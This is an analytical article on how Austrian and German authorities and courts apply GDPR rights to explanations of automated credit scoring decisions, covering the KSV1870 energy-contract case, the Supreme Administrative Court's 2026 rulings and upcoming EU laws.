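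In its March 2025 circular, sent twelve days after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Datenschutzbehörde told credit agencies to expect a high standard. A generic description of how scoring works would probably not be enough, and the explanation had to address the person's own case. The authority warned that it could fine even a company that had not realised its conduct was unlawful, if the company should have known. The circular itself would make it hard for an agency to claim ignorance. The authority was more guarded about who can ask for an explanation. It wrote that the ruling applied "in any event" where there was an automated decision, which left room for other cases.

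### Welcomed and rejected within a minute

The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) applied this standard on 25 September 2025 in a case about an electricity and gas contract. In October 2023, a service company had applied to the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft on behalf of a man later represented by noyb, a Vienna-based privacy organisation. The supplier's system welcomed him as a customer at 13:29 and rejected him at 13:30, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*.

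In between, the system had queried the credit agency KSV1870. The man said it received a score of 403 on the agency's "RiskIndicator", where higher scores are worse. A later letter from the supplier suggested that the supplier automatically rejected anyone who scored 400 or above. After the man threatened to sue over wrong or incomplete data, KSV1870 rechecked his score by hand and gave him a better one. The published decision omits the new score, so it is unclear whether it would have got him the contract.

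Both companies denied that they had made an automated decision within the meaning of Article 22. KSV1870 said it had only supplied information. The supplier said the rejection had not significantly affected the man, because he had found another contract. It also argued that it received up to 10,000 applications a month and could not have people check them all.

The DSB held that the supplier and KSV1870 had each made an automated decision. No human could have checked the application, queried the database, decided and written a rejection in a minute, and the supplier admitted that none had. The man had to spend time and money finding another supplier, and ended up with a worse contract. KSV1870's score was a decisive reason for the rejection, and perhaps the only one. *SCHUFA* applied to the agency even though the rejection came seven weeks before that ruling, because the Court of Justice's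 interpretations normally apply to earlier events too.

But only KSV1870 had breached Article 22. The DSB accepted that the supplier needed automated decisions to enter into contracts. Reviewing even 6,000 applications a month, at half an hour each, would take 3,000 hours, or about 18 full-time employees. This calculation favours the supplier, since a person would have to review only the applications the system was about to reject, and the DSB did not ask how many those were. The supplier had also let the man put his case and offered him a different tariff, though by then he had signed with a competitor.

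KSV1870 could not rely on any exception because it had no contract with the man, he had not consented, and the DSB found no law that authorised the scoring. The DSB prohibited the agency from calculating scores about him for automated decisions without his consent. If courts follow this reasoning, suppliers may automate their decisions but will have trouble finding an agency that can lawfully provide the decisive score.

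The supplier still owed him an explanation, because Article 15(1)(h) covers permitted automated decisions as well as prohibited ones. The supplier had told him only that his creditworthiness was insufficient and referred him to KSV1870's information. The agency had sent a list of variables and said that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The DSB called this trivial, because no other effect is possible. It also saw no value in telling him that payment problems count against a person and property counts in their favour, because anybody would guess that.

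It gave both companies four weeks to provide an explanation that:

- discloses which of his personal data and which mathematical and statistical principles go into the score;
- shows how much each input matters and how it influences the result;
- describes how the score can affect whether a contract comes about, continues or ends;
- is accessible and understandable to an average person.

The second requirement comes close to requiring disclosure of the weights, an issue on which German courts disagree. It is also difficult for the supplier to meet, because the supplier can explain its own cut-off but probably has to ask KSV1870 for the rest.

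KSV1870 had argued that its method of calculation was a trade secret and that it owed the man only the underlying principle. When the DSB asked whether it wanted to add anything in light of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it replied that the case was different and its explanation was precise enough. The DSB did not discuss the secrecy defence in its legal reasoning, and nothing in the decision suggests that KSV1870 submitted its formula so that the DSB could weigh the interests. That could be a weak point on appeal. Both companies could appeal to the Federal Administrative Court within four weeks, and an appeal would normally suspend the orders. No appeal has come to light.

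The Federal Administrative Court applied the ruling on 28 May 2025. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the court found a credit agency had given too little information about its purposes and the logic of its automated decisions. The complaint dated from December 2018. The agency was probably Bisnode again, since it had changed its name after a merger that took place on the same day as Bisnode's.

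The DSB's order of 14 October 2025 against a credit agency closely resembles the one against KSV1870. The complainant had asked how the agency calculated certain scores. According to the DSB's annual report, the agency's answer had not made clear where the data came from or who had received them, and the agency must also describe how the score might affect "potential" contracts. The report's summary of the case mentions no refused contract.

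### A possible decision is not enough

That omission may now defeat such a claim, because Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, requires that a concrete automated decision has been made about the person who asks.

The Verwaltungsgerichtshof rejected the DSB's broader reading on 17 December 2025, in a case about a direct marketing company that had assigned people to marketing categories. It still set aside the lower court's judgment on the DSB's appeal, because the lower court had not established whether there was an automated decision with sufficiently serious effects. The company had meanwhile supplied more information, but the headnote *RS Vwgh 2025/12/17 Ro 2023/04/0029* (2025) records that the DSB thought this still fell short. The dispute was therefore not moot.

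The court returned to the question on 11 June 2026, citing further rulings of 22 January and 21 May 2026. The facts were much closer to CK's this time. A man had emailed a credit agency in April 2021 to ask for his data, and complained to the DSB three months later. In January 2022 the DSB found that the agency owed him information under Article 15(1)(h). The agency appealed, and almost four years later the Federal Administrative Court dismissed the appeal.

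That court had found that a mail-order company looked up the man's score on 14 April 2019. Mail-order companies check scores to decide whether a customer may pay by invoice or in instalments, and a poor score can lead to an automatic refusal. Nobody had established whether the company refused him anything, but the Federal Administrative Court considered this unnecessary because the score was decisive for how businesses then treated their customers.

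The agency asked the Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) whether it was enough that the agency might "somehow, somewhere, sometime perhaps" have contributed to an automated decision about the man seeking an explanation. The court held that it was not and set the judgment aside. Without a finding that someone had made a concrete decision about him, the court could not assess whether the score had strongly influenced that decision or whether the decision had significantly affected him.

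The man could still win, because the Federal Administrative Court has to decide the case again. It can try to find out what the mail-order company did in April 2019, but more than seven years have passed, and the company may no longer have any record of it.

On the same day, the Supreme Administrative Court also narrowed what people can obtain through the general right of access. In a separate case, it ruled that a general economic statistic does not become personal data just because an agency uses it to calculate a consumer's score, as PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR Austrian court rules* explains. The score itself is personal data. The Federal Administrative Court had accepted the consumer's argument that the statistics were also his personal data, because the agency had selected them by his age and place of residence. The Supreme Administrative Court left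 open whether the agency had to disclose the statistics under Article 15(1)(h), which was at issue in parallel proceedings. Someone who cannot show that she was subject to an automated decision can therefore still get her score and her own data, but not the general statistics used to calculate the score.

### Does the wording support this?

Article 15(1)(h) requires information about the logic involved "at least in those cases" that fall under Article 22. The words "at least" suggest that the right could also extend to some profiling that does not lead to an automated decision, but the article doesn't define which profiling.

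Austria's Federal Administrative Court once read the right broadly. According to BDK Advokati's *Austrian authorities interpret GDPR access right*, the court held that a postal company that also published addresses and did direct marketing had to tell people about profiling even if the profiling had no legal or similarly significant effects.

The Supreme Administrative Court can cite in support the purpose on which the Court of Justice relied. If the explanation is mainly meant to let people contest a decision under Article 22(3), someone who has not been subject to a decision has nothing to contest. *SCHUFA* also fits this reading, because under that judgment the score's status depends on what the third party does with it.

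Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR provide a good argument for the other side, though. They require companies to inform people about the use of their data without waiting for a request, and they use the same words about automated decision-making and the logic involved. A company generally has to give this information when it collects the data or soon afterwards, often before it has decided anything. "The existence of automated decision-making" can therefore hardly mean a decision already taken about the person in those articles, and it would be odd if the same words meant something narrower in Article 15.

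One could reconcile the two by giving people different rights. Anyone whose data a company uses in a system for automated decisions would be entitled to a general account of how the system works, but only someone about whom it had made a decision could demand an explanation of the result. The man in the June case would then have been entitled to at least the general account. The Supreme Administrative Court decided his case without asking the Court of Justice which reading is correct.

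The stricter reading also disadvantages people who were never told about a decision. Suppose an online shop offers a customer only card payment and prepayment. She can't tell whether the shop refused to let her pay by invoice or doesn't offer that option to anyone. She can ask the credit agency who received her score, then ask the shop whether it made an automated decision. If the shop denies it or has deleted the data, she has little evidence to give a court.

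The number of queries makes this worse. According to the data protection blog datenschutz notizen, noyb coordinated access requests by 2,440 people concerning the credit agency CRIF and evaluated more than 40,000 query records, in which CRIF had passed on over 28,000 scores. That is an average of more than 11 scores per person, each of which may or may not have led to a decision.

Austrian authorities and administrative courts must investigate the facts themselves, so she does not have to prove everything alone. The DSB could ask the shop what it did, but this takes time and staff, which the DSB lacks. A company that tells its customers nothing is still better off than Unsere Wasserkraft, which sent a rejection email that mentioned creditworthiness.

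### How German courts deal with missing proof

German courts have made heavy reliance on a score easier to prove. LG Bayreuth presumes that a business which pays for an agency's scores relies heavily on them, unless the agency can show otherwise. This is sensible, since the agency knows its customers and the person scored usually does not. In March 2025, the regional court in Bamberg drew a similar inference from the commercial use of SCHUFA's scores and from letters from banks. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* notes that the Bamberg court did not require the score to be the only reason for a decision.

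The Austrian Supreme Administrative Court rejected much the same inference in June 2026. The Federal Administrative Court had pointed out that businesses paid for the scores and treated them as a decisive factor, but the Supreme Administrative Court held that this could not replace a finding about a concrete decision. The man's claim would not necessarily have succeeded under the Bayreuth presumption either, because presuming that a business relies on scores does not show that it refused anyone. In the Bayreuth case, several banks had refused the woman a loan, so the court only had to decide how much the score had mattered.

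Munich's higher regional court was stricter with a claimant who wanted to stop automated scoring. In an order of 14 July 2025, the court said that the GDPR requires a weighing of interests in each case and gives no basis for a general ban unless the claimant sets out concrete errors or unlawful processing in his own case (OLG München, 2025). The court unanimously intended to reject the appeal as obviously hopeless. The order does not contradict the Bayreuth presumption, because the dispute was about a ban, but it suggests that general objections to scoring are unlikely to succeed.

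The administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had referred the *SCHUFA* case to the Court of Justice, ruled on 19 November 2025 that SCHUFA had to explain the specific factors and weighting behind a person's score of 85.96%. The person's loan application had failed after SCHUFA calculated the score. The court required the data protection authority to enforce this duty, as PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports.

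Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros on 30 September 2025. The company had automatically rejected credit card applications and, according to datenschutz notizen, gave boilerplate answers to customers who asked why. Because the company had made the decisions itself, the authority did not have to work out how much a third party had relied on a score.

The Bayreuth, Wiesbaden and Hamburg cases involved people who had applied for credit and been refused. None of these decisions shows how the Austrian rule would apply to a person who knows only that someone looked up their score.

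### Laws that may widen or narrow the right

Two newer EU laws also provide for explanations, even when a computer did not make the decision alone. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most uses that the Act classifies as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. The duty falls on the business that uses the system, and a bank could not avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. However, Article 86 also requires an actual decision with legal or similarly significant effects, so it would not have helped the man in the June case. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

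Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and it is not obvious whether it also postponed Article 86, because that article is in a different chapter but depends on the same high-risk classification.

The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), whose rules member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, is more useful to borrowers. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can demand a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing, express their view and ask for a review. This could help a mail-order customer who wants to pay in instalments, but it would not normally help someone like CK or the energy customer, because an ordinary contract for continuing services or supplies is not a credit agreement,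 even if the customer pays monthly.

By contrast, the European Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 to amend the GDPR would restrict the right of access. A company could refuse an access request, or charge a fee for it, if the person was pursuing aims unrelated to data protection (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). Contesting an automated decision should not count as such an aim, since the GDPR itself grants that right, but companies would gain a new argument against applicants who want an explanation in order to sue. The proposal would also narrow the definition of personal data.

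The Commission also wants to change Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Unsere Wasserkraft would then not have needed the calculation about 18 employees. It would still have owed an explanation, because the DSB ordered one even though the decision was lawful under the present rules. The DSB expected the Council and Parliament to negotiate for at least two to three years, which would mean no result before late 2027.

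The Court of Justice may clarify the threshold sooner. On 13 August 2025 Austria's Supreme Court referred several questions to it about Article 22 and a mail-order company's use of scoring and profiling data (C-568/25). A consumer protection organisation had brought the case to stop the company's practice, under an Austrian law that lets such organisations seek injunctions. Because this kind of action challenges the practice as a whole, the organisation does not have to find out what the company's system decided about a particular customer on a particular day. The case was still pending when the Datenschutzbehörde published its annual report in March 2026.
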